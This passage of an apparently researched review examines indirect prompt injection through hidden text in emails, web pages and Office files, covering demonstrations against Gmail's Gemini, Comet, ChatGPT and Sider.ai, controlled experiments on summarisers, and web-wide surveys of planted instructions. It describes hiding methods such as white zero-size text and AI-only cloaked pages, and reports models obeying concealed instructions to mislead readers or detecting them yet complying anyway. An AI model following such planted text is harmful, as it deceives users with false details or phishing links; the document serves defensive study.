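The other was Kev Breen, who researches threats at the security company Immersive. In IT Brew's *In summary*, he showed screenshots of the attack still working on 15 July, five days after 0DIN published it. In his trial, however, Gemini's output began with a note that the email had a hidden warning in its signature. The summary therefore included the attacker's text along with a good reason to distrust it. Whether that is a success depends on the tester's criteria, and a demonstration that reports only "it worked" can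 leave out whether the summary also exposed the hidden text.

Google said it had not seen anyone using the technique in real attacks. Its spokesperson told IT Brew that the company trains its models to resist such attacks with exercises in which its own testers play the attacker. Kurt Knutsson, a technology columnist for Fox News, reported that Google was deploying updated safeguards. Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) lists several defences, including a growing collection of known malicious prompts and a filter that removes suspicious links from summaries. The filter would not have helped with 0DIN's version, which used a phone number. It also did not stop the Information Age reporter's link, if the filter was already running when the reporter tried the technique. None of these statements gives a date when the demonstrated email stopped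 working.

Dennis Xu, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, asked IT Brew what would happen if an attacker put a visible command in a 20-page email, or made the letters grey instead of white. As with text behind a spoiler tag, a recipient who asks for a summary of the email may never read the command, and a defence that looks for white or zero-size letters would miss it.

### Ten runs on a test set-up

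The Gemini reports show that an attack worked, but not how often. Gibney measured this in a 2026 test for the security company Forcepoint, described in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*. He tested an add-in he had built for Outlook, Microsoft's email program, rather than a shipped product. The add-in sent a message's headers and body to a short script, which joined them into one piece of text and passed it to the model Claude Haiku 4.5 with a plain instruction to summarise the email. He deliberately included no protection, and calls this the most vulnerable way to build such a system.

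The email displayed 537 characters to its reader, but the script sent the model 1,009. The other 472, nearly half of the model's input, were injected text in white letters of zero size. The only trace on screen was some extra space above the sign-off, which he notes an attacker could easily remove.

The hidden passage claimed to be the correct version of the email. It gave a different date and an invoice amount more than five times the real one, called the visible text an old draft, and told the model not to mention any of this. Gibney decided beforehand what would count as success, then ran the clean email and the injected one ten times each.

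| Content of the summary | Clean email | Injected email |
|---|---|---|
| False amount, 46,200 euros | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| False date and time | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Person named in the visible email | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Deadline in the visible email | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The last two rows are more troubling because the summaries contained the false details without the true ones, and none mentioned the notice or the supposed draft. A summary that gave both amounts would have prompted a careful reader to check the message. Breen's Gemini summary made the hidden text apparent, while Gibney's did not. The instruction to keep quiet may be the reason, but the products, models and messages also differed, so these two tests can't establish the cause.

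Gibney also looked at whether the hiding styles would remain after the email was sent. Outlook's normal editor strips most of them from pasted text, though it allows white text on a white background. When a program sent the email directly, Outlook did not remove the styles on arrival. An attacker would therefore need a script to send the message, which anyone running a phishing campaign already has.

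The injected email differed from the clean one in having both hidden text and an instruction, so his test cannot separate their effects, as he acknowledges. A third email with the same passage in visible text would have helped. If its summary had matched the injected email's, the hiding would have served only to keep the recipient from noticing the passage, as with Brave's comment.

The security company CloudSEK built a page with a few harmless paragraphs on a medical subject and dozens of hidden copies of a passage telling readers to paste a command into their own computers. The command used in the test was harmless. A separate hidden instruction told the summariser to output that passage and ignore everything else. In most cases, the commercial summariser Sider.ai output only the planted steps; otherwise it added a line or two about the visible text. CloudSEK's own browser extension gave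 the same result. CloudSEK credits the repetition with displacing the real content, but gives no counts. Repetition raised success rates for Xiong and colleagues, but in CloudSEK's test the separate instruction might have been enough without it.

### Hidden reviews, and what has changed since 2024

In December 2024, the Guardian tested ChatGPT search with hidden reviews of a camera. Unlike the attacks described so far, these contained no instructions to the model.

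Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Manipulated With Hidden Instructions* adds that the testers began with a control page that had no hidden text, from which ChatGPT produced a normal answer. This makes it less likely that ChatGPT simply reviewed every camera favourably. heise online reported that only paying customers could use the search tool at the time. According to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT search found vulnerable to manipulation*, OpenAI did not comment on the particular case. Greshake and colleagues and Mark Riedl had both manipulated Bing more than a year earlier, in early 2023, so Digital Watch is wrong to call the ChatGPT test the first proof of such manipulation on a live AI search tool.

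In the same weeks, the security company Tenable was trying to report a related problem to OpenAI. Tenable's website checked the headers of each request. If they matched those of ChatGPT's search tool, the site returned a page containing an injection, and all other visitors got a harmless page. This hides text more thoroughly than any CSS rule, because the server never sends the injected text to other visitors, who would find nothing even if they selected the whole page or read its source. When Tenable published its advisory, which credits the Guardian's article, OpenAI had not yet deployed a fix.

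The models and the search tool have changed a lot since then, so the Guardian's result doesn't show how ChatGPT treats hidden reviews now. On 29 May 2026, the security company Permiso published *ChatGPhish*, which covers a related attack and follows up its work on email summaries in Microsoft's Copilot. According to Expert Insights' *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page* (2026), an attacker adds a short passage to a web page, and ChatGPT's summary then contains links or images that the attacker chose. ChatGPT's interface makes the links clickable and loads the images automatically.

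The automatic loading makes this worse than a false warning in plain text. The user's browser requests the image from the attacker's server, which reveals her IP address, her browser type and the time of the request, even if she ignores the summary. The image can also be a QR code that, if scanned, opens the attacker's site on her phone, outside any protection her computer has. PointGuard AI's *Any Web Page Can Turn ChatGPT Into a Phisher* says that Permiso reported the problem to OpenAI in late April 2026 and that nobody had confirmed a fix by the time of publication.

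Planted claims could still mislead AI tools in 2026, at least when the text was visible. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published an article on his own website about his supposed talent for eating hot dogs. He told Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he was following up a tip that AI tools were easy to manipulate. Futurism reports that less than a day later, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the story, while Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it as fact. Some answers included a warning that the story might be a joke, until Germain added a line to the article saying it wasn't.

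Germain's article hid nothing and contained no instruction to a model. Its claims were also easier to get into an AI answer, because hardly anyone else had published anything about hot dog eating among technology reporters, while the Guardian's hidden reviews had to compete with other text on the same page. Hiding the text would make the manipulation harder for readers to discover by checking the source. Readers who followed the link to Germain's article could see what kind of source it was, but a reader who went back to the Guardian's camera page would have seen none of the summary's praise there, and might have supposed that ChatGPT had weighed up the reviews for her.

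### Success rates, real attacks and present exposure

The demonstrations prove that hidden text could manipulate Comet, Gmail, Sider.ai and ChatGPT at the time of each test. Most of the testers sell security products or compete with the target, but that matters little here because one success is enough to prove that an attack is possible. The demonstrations are much weaker evidence of how often an attack would succeed.

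| Test | Target | How the text was hidden | Runs reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaikin and Sahib, July–August 2025 | Comet, shipped | Spoiler tag | No count |
| Trail of Bits, April 2025 | Comet before launch | No hiding described | No count |
| Figueroa, July 2025 | Gemini in Gmail, shipped | White, zero size | No count |
| Gibney, 2026 | Test set-up | White, zero size | 10 clean, 10 injected |
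| CloudSEK | Sider.ai, shipped, and a test set-up | Transparent, zero size | "Majority", no count |
| The Guardian, December 2024 | ChatGPT search, shipped | Hidden page text | One test of reviews without instructions |

Gibney's ten successes in ten runs, the only full count, show that the result was stable for the one email he tried, but they are little evidence about other emails. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* each time, ten independent runs all succeed with probability *p*¹⁰. At *p* = 0.74 that is about 5%, so ten successes in ten independent runs would rule out true rates much below 74% at the usual 95% confidence level. But Gibney's runs were nearly copies of each other, because he used the same email and model each time and set the model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters its choice of words, to zero.

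Selection makes all of these attacks look more reliable than they are. A tester adjusts the wording until something works, publishes that version and rarely reports the prompts that failed. The misspelled notice in the Comet audit is a rare glimpse of the discarded attempts. An attacker can adjust the wording too, so the best attempt is the right one for a company defending a product to consider. But it doesn't show what share of planted instructions would succeed. Estimating that requires testing many prompts on many pages and counting the failures.

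Demonstrations do not show how often anyone attempts this against real users. Google's statement that it had seen no active attacks using 0DIN's technique is some evidence, but it dates from July 2025, and Google had the most to lose from reporting otherwise.

Whether a product is still vulnerable is the hardest thing to learn from old tests, because companies can change a model or filter overnight without telling anyone. Retests help, but a successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one. Brave's attack worked again on 28 July, which was enough to show that the first fix was inadequate. When the attack failed on 13 August, Brave learned only that the versions it had tried no longer worked on Comet, and within weeks it was reporting the problem again.

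## Controlled experiments on summaries

Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, measured how often hidden instructions changed a model's summary of a web page. They made 141 simple pages, such as blogs, product listings, tutorials and privacy policies, and a copy of each with an instruction hidden in it.

For each injected copy, the researchers picked one of eight hiding methods at random. Two used blocks of text in the page body, one with `display:none` and one with zero opacity. The others used an HTML comment, a script element, the page's meta description, an image's alternative text, an `aria-label` (a name that screen readers announce) and a custom attribute holding the instruction encoded in base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits.

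The researchers loaded each page in an automated browser and collected its full HTML and its visible text. They gave both to two models, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Google's Gemma 9B IT, and each wrote a one-paragraph summary. Because the full HTML includes all eight hiding places, the experiment tests what the models did with hidden instructions, not whether a tool would have passed those instructions to them.

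One page held customer reviews. The summary of the clean copy was neutral and described the reviews as nonsensical strings of business jargon, so at least some of the pages contained filler. The meta description of the injected copy included an instruction to write like a pirate, and the model followed it.

Verma and Yadav read the summaries of the injected pages and judged whether each instruction had worked. They counted 41 successes for Llama 4 Scout (about 29%) and 22 for Gemma (about 16%). The paper gives the number of injected pages as 140 in one place and 141 in another, but the rounded rates are the same with either number.

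### Similarity scores

Verma and Yadav also compared each injected page's summary with the summary of its clean copy, using two automatic measures. ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though other words may come in between. From the length of that sequence it calculates:

precision = shared words / words in the new summary

recall = shared words / words in the original summary

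F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the clean summary is "The film club meets on Tuesday" and the new one is "On Tuesday the film club meets". The longest shared sequence is "the film club meets", four words out of six, so all three scores are 0.67. If the new summary is instead "The film club meets on Thursday", the shared sequence has five words and the scores rise to 0.83, even though the summary is now false.

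The other measure uses SBERT, a type of language model that converts a passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors, *a* and *b*, line up:

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Vectors that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. Cosine similarity handles the reordered sentence much better than ROUGE-L does, but it would probably still give a high score to a summary with one wrong day.

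The average ROUGE-L score was 0.30 for Llama 4 Scout and 0.33 for Gemma. These look like large changes, but most of them can't be the work of the hidden instructions. Even if all 41 of Llama's successful pages had scored zero, the other 99 would have needed an average of only 0.43 to produce the overall figure:

0.3011 × 140 / 99 = 0.43

So where the judges saw no effect, the two summaries still shared less than half their wording on this measure. The same calculation for Gemma gives 0.39. A model asked to summarise the same page twice often uses different wording each time. Verma and Yadav report no comparison between two summaries of the same clean page, which would have shown how much of the difference came from this variation.

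The SBERT averages were almost equal, at 0.698 for Llama and 0.695 for Gemma, although the instructions worked nearly twice as often on Llama. The scores did carry some information, since the largest drops in ROUGE-L came with meta descriptions and transparent text, both of which produced many successes. But a model can score low without following an instruction, for example by rewording an honest summary or telling the user that the page contains a suspicious passage. A manipulated summary can also score high if the change is small, like the false invoice amount in Gibney's email test, which took up only a few characters.

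The manual judgements are the better evidence, but they also have a weakness. The judges knew which summaries came from injected pages, and the paper describes no independent check of their judgements. This hardly matters when the injected instruction is to write like a pirate, but it could matter when the instruction is to sound slightly more favourable.

### Ranking the hiding methods

Verma and Yadav call meta descriptions and transparent text the most successful methods. Their table of successes has four rows:

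| Hiding place | Llama 4 Scout | Gemma 9B IT |
|---|---|---|
| Meta description | 17 | 6 |
| HTML comment | 12 | 7 |
| Zero-opacity text | 10 | 9 |
| Script element | 2 | 0 |

These add up to the totals of 41 and 22, so the other four methods apparently produced no successes. The three methods that worked well rank in opposite orders for Gemma and Llama.

The table gives the number of successes for each method but not the success rate. If the method for each page was picked at random with equal probability, each of the eight methods would be used on about 18 of the 141 pages on average, but chance could easily give one method 10 pages and another 25. Llama's success rate could therefore be anywhere from about 70% to 100% for meta descriptions (17 successes) and from 40% to 100% for transparent text (10 successes). The paper also doesn't say whether every method was tested with the same instructions.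 The sample is good enough to separate methods that often worked from those that rarely or never did, but not to rank the successful ones. Even a method with no successes in 18 pages could plausibly have a true success rate of up to about 15%.

The way Verma and Yadav collected the visible text may explain why the zero-opacity instruction worked 19 times across the two models and the `display:none` instruction never did. They do not name the property they used. If it was `innerText`, it would have dropped the `display:none` block and kept the transparent one, so the models would have seen the transparent instruction twice, once as markup and once as an ordinary sentence.

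A fair ranking of hiding methods would use each one to place the same instruction on the same page. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *WIPI*, came close to this in tests of web-reading plugins for ChatGPT. They hid the same ten instructions on the same four pages using tiny letters, matching colour, zero opacity and off-screen placement. Success rates ranged from 93% to 97%. Such a small difference is to be expected, because all four styles are lost when a tool extracts a page's text, so the model receives the same words. They did not test the instructions in plain view, so it is unclear whether hiding them changed anything for the model.

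*CrackedPDFs* pairs each clean PDF with an injected copy and varies the position and appearance of the hidden text. Its design could support a ranking for PDFs, but it also lacks a version with visible injected text, because it excludes combinations that a reader would notice.

### 5,200 summaries of real web pages

Khodayari and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, using instructions written by other people. They randomly selected 100 different instructions from the thousands found in their survey of the public web, each with a page it came from. They converted each page into four formats (plain text, HTML, a snapshot and a raw response) and asked 13 models to summarise every version, for a total of 5,200 runs. They checked each run by hand to see whether the model had followed the instruction instead of summarising, and whether it had pointed the instruction out.

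The experiment covered 13 models: three small (up to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model), five medium, three large, and two closed-source models of undisclosed size, one of which was GPT-5.4. Together they followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%.

The small models account for 50 of those 81. On plain text, they complied in 8.0% of runs, compared with roughly 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. The published figures imply that the closed-source models complied in five of 800 runs, and that all or nearly all of those five were on plain text. Large models complied more often than medium ones (1.2% of runs compared with 0.6%), so compliance did not fall steadily with size.

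Plain text had by far the highest compliance rate of the four representations. But many runs on HTML and raw responses ended in an error because the page was too long for the model's context window. These runs count as non-compliance, which lowers the rate without showing that the model resisted. Dividing each rate by the share of runs that finished corrects for this. For HTML, 79.7% of runs finished, so the corrected rate is 1.4% instead of 1.1%.

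| Representation | Compliance, all runs | Errors | Compliance, finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

Correcting for failed runs shrinks the gap between plain text and HTML only slightly. The correction assumes that the failed runs would have gone like the finished ones, which may be wrong because small models were the most likely both to fail and to comply. But for errors to explain the whole gap, models would have had to comply in about 14% of the failed HTML runs, and even the small models complied in only 8% of plain-text runs. Khodayari and colleagues' own data don't support their claim that richer representations often reduce compliance only by causing such failures.

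The four versions of a page also did not always contain the instruction. Plain text from BeautifulSoup leaves out response headers, comments and metadata, where most of the instructions in the survey were. The researchers drew their 100 at random, so the models may never have received many of them in plain text. If half were missing, the rate among runs where the model received the instruction would be 7.8%, not 3.9%. This can't have created the gap with HTML, because whatever survives stripping is also in the HTML. But 3.9% is probably too low as a measure of how models treat an instruction they receive.

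Each model saw the same 100 instructions, so the comparison between representations is fair, but the overall success rate is less certain than it would be if the 5,200 runs were independent. A single easy instruction could account for 13 successes on plain text alone. A different sample of 100 might give a noticeably different rate.

### Missing cues or shorter input

Khodayari and colleagues attribute the higher rate on plain text to the loss of cues, such as comment markers and style rules, that show a model which text is hidden. The length of the input could also explain the gap. A 30-word instruction makes up 3% of a 1,000-word page, but only 0.15% of the page's HTML if that runs to 20,000 words, and a model might overlook it for that reason alone. The HTML versions had both more cues and more text, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

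If length alone determined the compliance rate, the snapshots should have had a higher rate than the HTML, because they were much shorter. Their rate was about as low, but this may be partly because a snapshot usually omits text hidden with `display:none` or `visibility:hidden`, so the models may never have received some of the instructions.

Verma and Yadav's results are evidence against relying on cues. Their models had the full HTML, including the comment markers, and Llama 4 Scout still followed 12 of an estimated 18 instructions in comments. Those pages were simple and artificial, so there was probably less text to compete with the instruction. The models and instructions also differed, which limits what the comparison can prove.

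A researcher could easily test this directly by padding the plain text with harmless words until it was as long as the HTML, then running it again. If compliance fell from 3.9% to about 1.4%, length would be enough to explain the gap. If it stayed near 3.9%, the cues would be the likelier explanation. The answer matters to anyone building a summariser, because sending raw code costs more and fails more often, and the cues are the only reason to accept those drawbacks.

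### Noticing an instruction and following it

The closed-source models pointed out the injection in 25.1% of runs, the medium models in 20.7%, the large models in 13.8% and the small models in 4.8%. In most runs, the model neither warned about the injection nor complied with it. It wrote a summary and ignored the instruction, or never received it. This happened in about 70% of runs, if no failed run counts as a warning or as compliance.

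In six runs, a model identified the malicious instruction and followed it anyway. One switched to German, and others warned about the page while giving the requested output. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that detection is not the same as resistance. The six runs show this, but they are only about 0.7% of the 838 runs with a warning. Models complied in about 2% of finished runs without one. A model that detects an instruction therefore seems less likely to follow it, though the two groups of runs also differ in their models and instructions. A warning is still useful when the model complies, as it was in Kev Breen's Gemini summary.

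### Why the rates disagree

Verma and Yadav's 29% and the 3.9% of Khodayari and colleagues measure different things. Verma and Yadav gave their models full HTML as well as visible text, so the nearest figure in the larger experiment, by Khodayari and colleagues, is the 1.1% for HTML. The two studies therefore disagree by more than the difference between 29% and 3.9%.

Much of the difference probably comes from the instructions. A model can write like a pirate and still summarise the page. Many of the instructions from the public web ask for something incompatible with a summary, such as a list of random numbers, and the people who wrote them were often trying to disrupt scrapers, programs that copy pages in bulk. Most of these instructions also open with a familiar phrase telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, which developers have had years to train their models against.

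Wu and colleagues found that wording can greatly affect whether instructions succeed. They put their ten instructions inside a template that told the model to disregard what it had been asked, gave permission in advance and repeated itself several times. On the Web Pilot plugin, the instructions succeeded 97% of the time with the template and 35.5% without it. Removing only the part of the template that forbade a summary lowered the rate to 31%. When the user explicitly asked for a summary, the full template still worked in 93% of runs.

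Wu and colleagues tested ChatGPT plugins and custom GPTs as they were in early 2024, with average success rates above 90% on both. The same template would probably not do as well against a current product. The comparison within the study is still informative, because the rate nearly tripled while the plugin and the instructions stayed the same.

Researchers also differ in what they count as compliance. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), a test of instructions written in invisible Unicode characters, counts a run as compliant only if the output contains the hidden answer and not the visible one. It labels an output with both answers "partial". By that rule, a summary that gave both the real and the false invoice amounts would not count as compliant, even though its reader would be unsure which to pay.

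| Study | Instructions | Counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and Yadav | Written for the experiment | A judge sees the intended effect in the summary | 29% and 16% |
| Khodayari and colleagues | Found on public web pages | Model follows the instruction instead of the task | 3.9% on plain text |
| Wu and colleagues | Ten tasks in a tuned template | Agent carries out the task | 93% with a summary request |
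| *Reverse CAPTCHA* | Invisible characters | Hidden answer appears without the visible one | At most 16.9% without tools |

The last rate also depends on whether a model can decode the characters. Compliance rose sharply when models had tools for writing a decoding program. A weak model might score well on that test only because it couldn't read the message.

The chance that a summary of a random web page has been manipulated also depends on how many pages contain hidden instructions, so none of these figures measures it. An average of the four rates would also be meaningless.

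### False claims in current products

The experiments so far all used instructions. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, tested false claims without any instruction, on products as they stood in October 2026. The tests used Microsoft Office files, not web pages, but the mechanism is similar. Word can hide text from the reader, much as `display:none` does on a web page, and many text-extraction programs still read it.

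Li prepared a compliance report with a hidden sentence claiming that the company had passed a SOC 2 Type II audit, an independent check of its security controls. He uploaded the file to four chat assistants and asked each one for a summary ten times. The attack counted as successful only if the answer adopted the claim without noting anything wrong. It succeeded in all ten runs with each of Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, and in none with ChatGPT.

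In another file, the visible report said that a transfer was "authorized", and the only hidden text was "un", directly before that word. Gemini and Copilot each got this wrong ten times out of ten and Claude nine times, while ChatGPT again made no mistakes. The change would barely affect a ROUGE-L score, since a whole summary might differ by one word.

To find out whether the model or the file reader was responsible, Li gave extracted text directly to GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 and asked whether the company had any security certification. All three reported the false one in every run, and none did with text from a clean copy. GPT-5.6's failure suggests that ChatGPT did well because its file reader dropped the hidden words or marked them as hidden, but Li could not inspect the products to confirm this.

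The models were told to rely only on the extracted text, which contained the claim, so they did not make a reasoning error. The low compliance rates in the larger web experiment apply only to hidden instructions, so they provide little reassurance about hidden claims.

Results varied widely among coding agents that could choose how to open the file. Claude Code adopted the false certification in two of ten runs, while the Claude assistant adopted it in all ten. Claude Code usually unpacked the file and looked at its parts, where the hidden setting is visible. Notion, a document application, let Li switch between models. One of them, Grok 4.6, was never misled, because it also looked at an image of the rendered document.

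Li used few documents for each type of attack, and ten runs with one file are better evidence about that file than about Office documents in general. Most attacks on the chat assistants worked in every run or in none, which suggests that each assistant usually handles a given file the same way each time. Claude's assistant was an exception, since two of Li's other attacks misled it in only about half the runs. The coding agents' results varied more because the agents choose their tools afresh in each run. The evidence on web pages has a larger gap. The newest well-known model that Khodayari and colleagues tested was GPT-5.4, and there appears to be no comparable test of web summaries on the models of late 2026.

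### Spoiler tags and collapsed sections

No controlled experiment appears to have isolated spoiler tags or collapsed sections either. Verma and Yadav used neither, and Khodayari and colleagues report no separate results for either. The main evidence on spoiler tags is still Brave's demonstration on Comet.

The missing experiment would be simple to run. A researcher could take one forum thread, add the same comment in plain view, behind a spoiler tag or inside a closed section, and ask for summaries of each version and of the thread without the comment. With the HTML tags stripped, the plain and spoiler-tagged comments would normally be identical, so any difference in compliance would be due to chance. With `innerText`, the model would not receive the comment in the closed section.

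The effect is harder to predict when a model receives raw HTML, because the hidden comment may come with a label such as `class="spoiler"`. The label might lead the model to discount the comment, or to give it more weight, since spoiler tags in ordinary threads often hide the most important part of the plot.

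## Hidden instructions found on the public web

The largest count of hidden instructions on real web pages comes from a survey by Khodayari and colleagues, who also took the instructions for their summary experiment from it. Demonstrations and experiments cannot show how often people plant such instructions on real pages.

### Searching by phrase

They processed about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This gave them 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). Running a machine-learning detector over so many pages would have cost too much, so they searched for fixed phrases. They took wording from earlier papers and industry reports and swapped in alternatives, such as "commands" for "instructions", which produced 3,963 phrases.

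The search returned 27,860 matches. Many were harmless, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Two reviewers grouped similar matches, inspected examples from the groups and went through the unresolved ones individually. They accepted matches in response headers automatically, since standard headers have no use for such wording. In the end they kept 12,075 matches, or 43%, on 9,676 pages:

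9,676 / 1,200,000,000 ≈ 8 per million

That is about one page in 124,000, and it includes pages where the instruction was in plain view.

The researchers then added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines that find servers by scanning network addresses instead of following links. This brought the total to 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages. The extra results can't improve the estimate of prevalence because the researchers searched both services only for matching pages.

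Eight per million is a lower bound, because the search would miss instructions written in another language, phrased unusually or placed inside an image. It would also miss sites that, like Tenable's, send the injected page only to AI tools. The search could not find hidden false claims, such as a fake camera review, because they contain no telltale phrase. There appears to be no comparable count of hidden false claims.

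Hidden instructions can be far more common where people expect software to evaluate what they write and could benefit from the result. Search Engine Journal cites a May 2026 study of 196,682 résumés, about 1% of which contained hidden prompt injections. That is more than a thousand times the rate on web pages.

### Many copies, few authors

There are far fewer people behind these instructions than pages containing them. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the 15,387 instances into 363 templates, each a group of instructions that differ by only a few words. Just 54 templates cover 95% of the instances. The most common is a request for random numbers, which appears 3,504 times on 373 hosts. Another, a request for a story on some topic, appears 1,463 times on only two hosts.

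One template, an instruction to the model to repeat a fixed string without end, appears 1,023 times on 1,018 hosts. Instructions also appear 1,022 times in a response header called X-LLM, on 1,017 hosts. The counts are so close that these are probably the same text, and a single operator or piece of server software could have put it on all the hosts.

Site operators were responsible for 81% of the instructions found in Common Crawl. People posting their own material on somebody else's platform, such as employers on a job board, accounted for 18%. Comments on forums, blogs and social media made up the remaining 2%, or 220 instructions on 127 pages. Brave's attack on Comet, which started much of the public discussion, used a comment, the least common of these three sources.

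### Placement and visibility

Of the 15,387 instances, 10,779 (70%) were non-rendered text. Of these, 7,887 were in response headers, 1,996 were in structured data (machine-readable descriptions that sites publish mainly for search engines), and the rest were in comments and metadata.

The other 4,608 instances were in HTML elements, whose text is much more likely to reach a summariser. In January 2026, Khodayari and colleagues reopened the pages to check whether a person could see the text. They judged 2,703 instructions non-visible and 236 visible. Another 1,583 had gone, and 86 were on pages that failed to load. So 92% of the instructions they could still check were non-visible by their criteria.

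| Reason for judging the text non-visible | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast with the background below 4.5 | 2,397 | 54 |
| Covered by another element | 1,860 | 37 |
| Outside the viewport | 1,802 | 131 |
| Letters of a pixel or less | 1,358 | 11 |
| Element a pixel wide or high, or less | 851 | 27 |
| `display:none` or `visibility:hidden` | 281 | 18 |
| Clipping or masking | 108 | 9 |
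| Stacked behind another layer | 29 | 3 |
| Zero opacity | 20 | 3 |
| Pushed far off-screen | 20 | 5 |

The instructions met about three criteria each on average. Few of them used `display:none`, although many accounts of hidden text mention it first.

Two of these criteria can catch text that people are able to read. The contrast ratio compares the luminance, or brightness, of the letters and the background on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white:

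contrast ratio = (lighter luminance + 0.05) / (darker luminance + 0.05)

Contrast ratios range from 1 for white text on white to 21 for black on white. Mid-grey text (`#777777`) on white has a ratio of 4.48, so it just misses the threshold of 4.5. That threshold comes from accessibility guidelines and was chosen to allow for weaker eyesight.

The viewport is the part of a page that fits in the window, so a footer lies outside it until the visitor scrolls down. Khodayari and colleagues list text pushed far off-screen as a separate method, with only 20 cases. So unless their viewport test scrolled first, many of its 1,802 cases could be ordinary text lower down the page.

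The host counts give a rough idea of how much this matters. The 2,703 non-visible instructions came from 139 hosts. The eight stricter criteria flagged at most 113 hosts between them, even if no host appears twice:

18 + 27 + 9 + 11 + 3 + 5 + 37 + 3 = 113

On at least 26 of the 139 hosts, the instructions were judged hidden solely because of their contrast or viewport position. The evidence of hiding is stronger when counted by instance, because half of the 2,703 instances had letters of a pixel or less, which nobody can read. However, all of those were on 11 hosts.

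### What the instructions asked for

Two researchers labelled the instructions by purpose and allowed more than one label each, so the following counts add up to more than 15,387.

| Purpose | Instances | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the model | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers |
| Protecting data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this page |
| Identifying AI bots | 3,096 | 245 | Include a certain word in the reply |
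| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task |
| Manipulating reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Praise a product or cite this page |
| Extracting data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the developer's instructions |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive. Their own host counts show how closely the two go together. The survey found instructions on 2,042 hosts in all, so the number of hosts with both kinds must be at least:

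1,864 + 1,795 − 2,042 = 1,617

At least 87% of the hosts with a disruptive instruction also had a protective one. One notice contains both an instruction to output random numbers and a declaration that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property. The owners of such sites look more like people trying to repel scrapers than like attackers. The survey's total is therefore a poor count of attacks, although a reader can still get random numbers instead of a summary, whatever the owner's motive.

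Bot identification can also affect people it was not meant for. A job advert in the dataset contains an instruction for AI assistants to begin any summary or application by admitting to being a bot. An applicant who writes her own letter but uses a summariser to condense the advert might see this admission in the summary and wonder where it came from. If the assistant writes her letter, the admission reveals this to the employer.

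Instructions that manipulate reputation are the most likely to mislead the reader of a summary. They were on 1,257 pages across all three data sources, or at most about one page per million even if all of them came from Common Crawl. Product and content promotion was the largest group. Another 542 instructions demanded that the model cite the page as an authoritative source, and a template found on a single host has almost the same count. Ordinary businesses do this too. In February 2026, according to Search Engine Journal, Microsoft found 31 companies hiding prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons to get themselves into an assistant's memory.

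The rate of injections was lower among the 10,000 most visited domains and rose sharply beyond the top 100,000, though job boards, shopping sites and web hosts had higher rates even near the top of the ranking. Eight per million is an average over all pages, but people ask for summaries of some pages far more often than others, so the chance that a summarised page contains an injection could be higher or lower.

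### Age and turnover

Khodayari and colleagues also looked up older copies of the 9,676 Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Where a copy existed, 93% of pages already contained an instruction three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% a year earlier. They conclude that the instructions are long-lived.

That conclusion needs some care because the method starts with pages that still had an instruction in October 2025. The sample therefore excludes any page where a site added an instruction in early 2025 and removed it that summer. The visibility check instead followed instructions forward in time, and by January 2026 about a third of those in HTML elements had disappeared. The two groups differ, since an administrator may leave a header alone for years while a job advert expires within weeks. The forward check is the better guide for text in the body of a page, which is what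 most summarisers read.

### Three industry reports

In April 2026, Google published a scan of several Common Crawl snapshots. Its researchers searched for well-known phrases, had Gemini judge whether each suspicious passage fitted the rest of its document, and then reviewed the results by hand. They describe the kinds of instruction they found but give no totals.

Many of the hidden instructions were pranks. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* mentions one that tells visiting assistants to tweet like a baby bird. Some authors offered guidance, such as context that a summary should include. Others promoted their business or tried to turn AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that streams endless text. The malicious instructions were meant to steal data or destroy files. Google thought the theft attempts were crude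 and judged one example to be an author's experiment.

Google's most quoted result is that detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Without the counts, readers can't tell how much weight this deserves. A 32% rise could easily be chance if it was from 25 detections to 33, but not if it was from 2,500 to 3,300. Common Crawl's snapshots also vary in size between 2 and 3 billion pages, and Google does not say whether it corrected for this. Google bases its forecast that attacks will grow in scale and sophistication mainly on other grounds, such as more capable AI systems and cheaper automation for attackers.

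*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, draws on data from the company's own monitoring. It presents 12 cases and gives percentages for a larger set, but not the size of that set. The most common aim was irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by data destruction (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). These percentages are close to 6/21, 3/21 and 2/21, so the set may be as small as 21, although any multiple of 21 would also fit.

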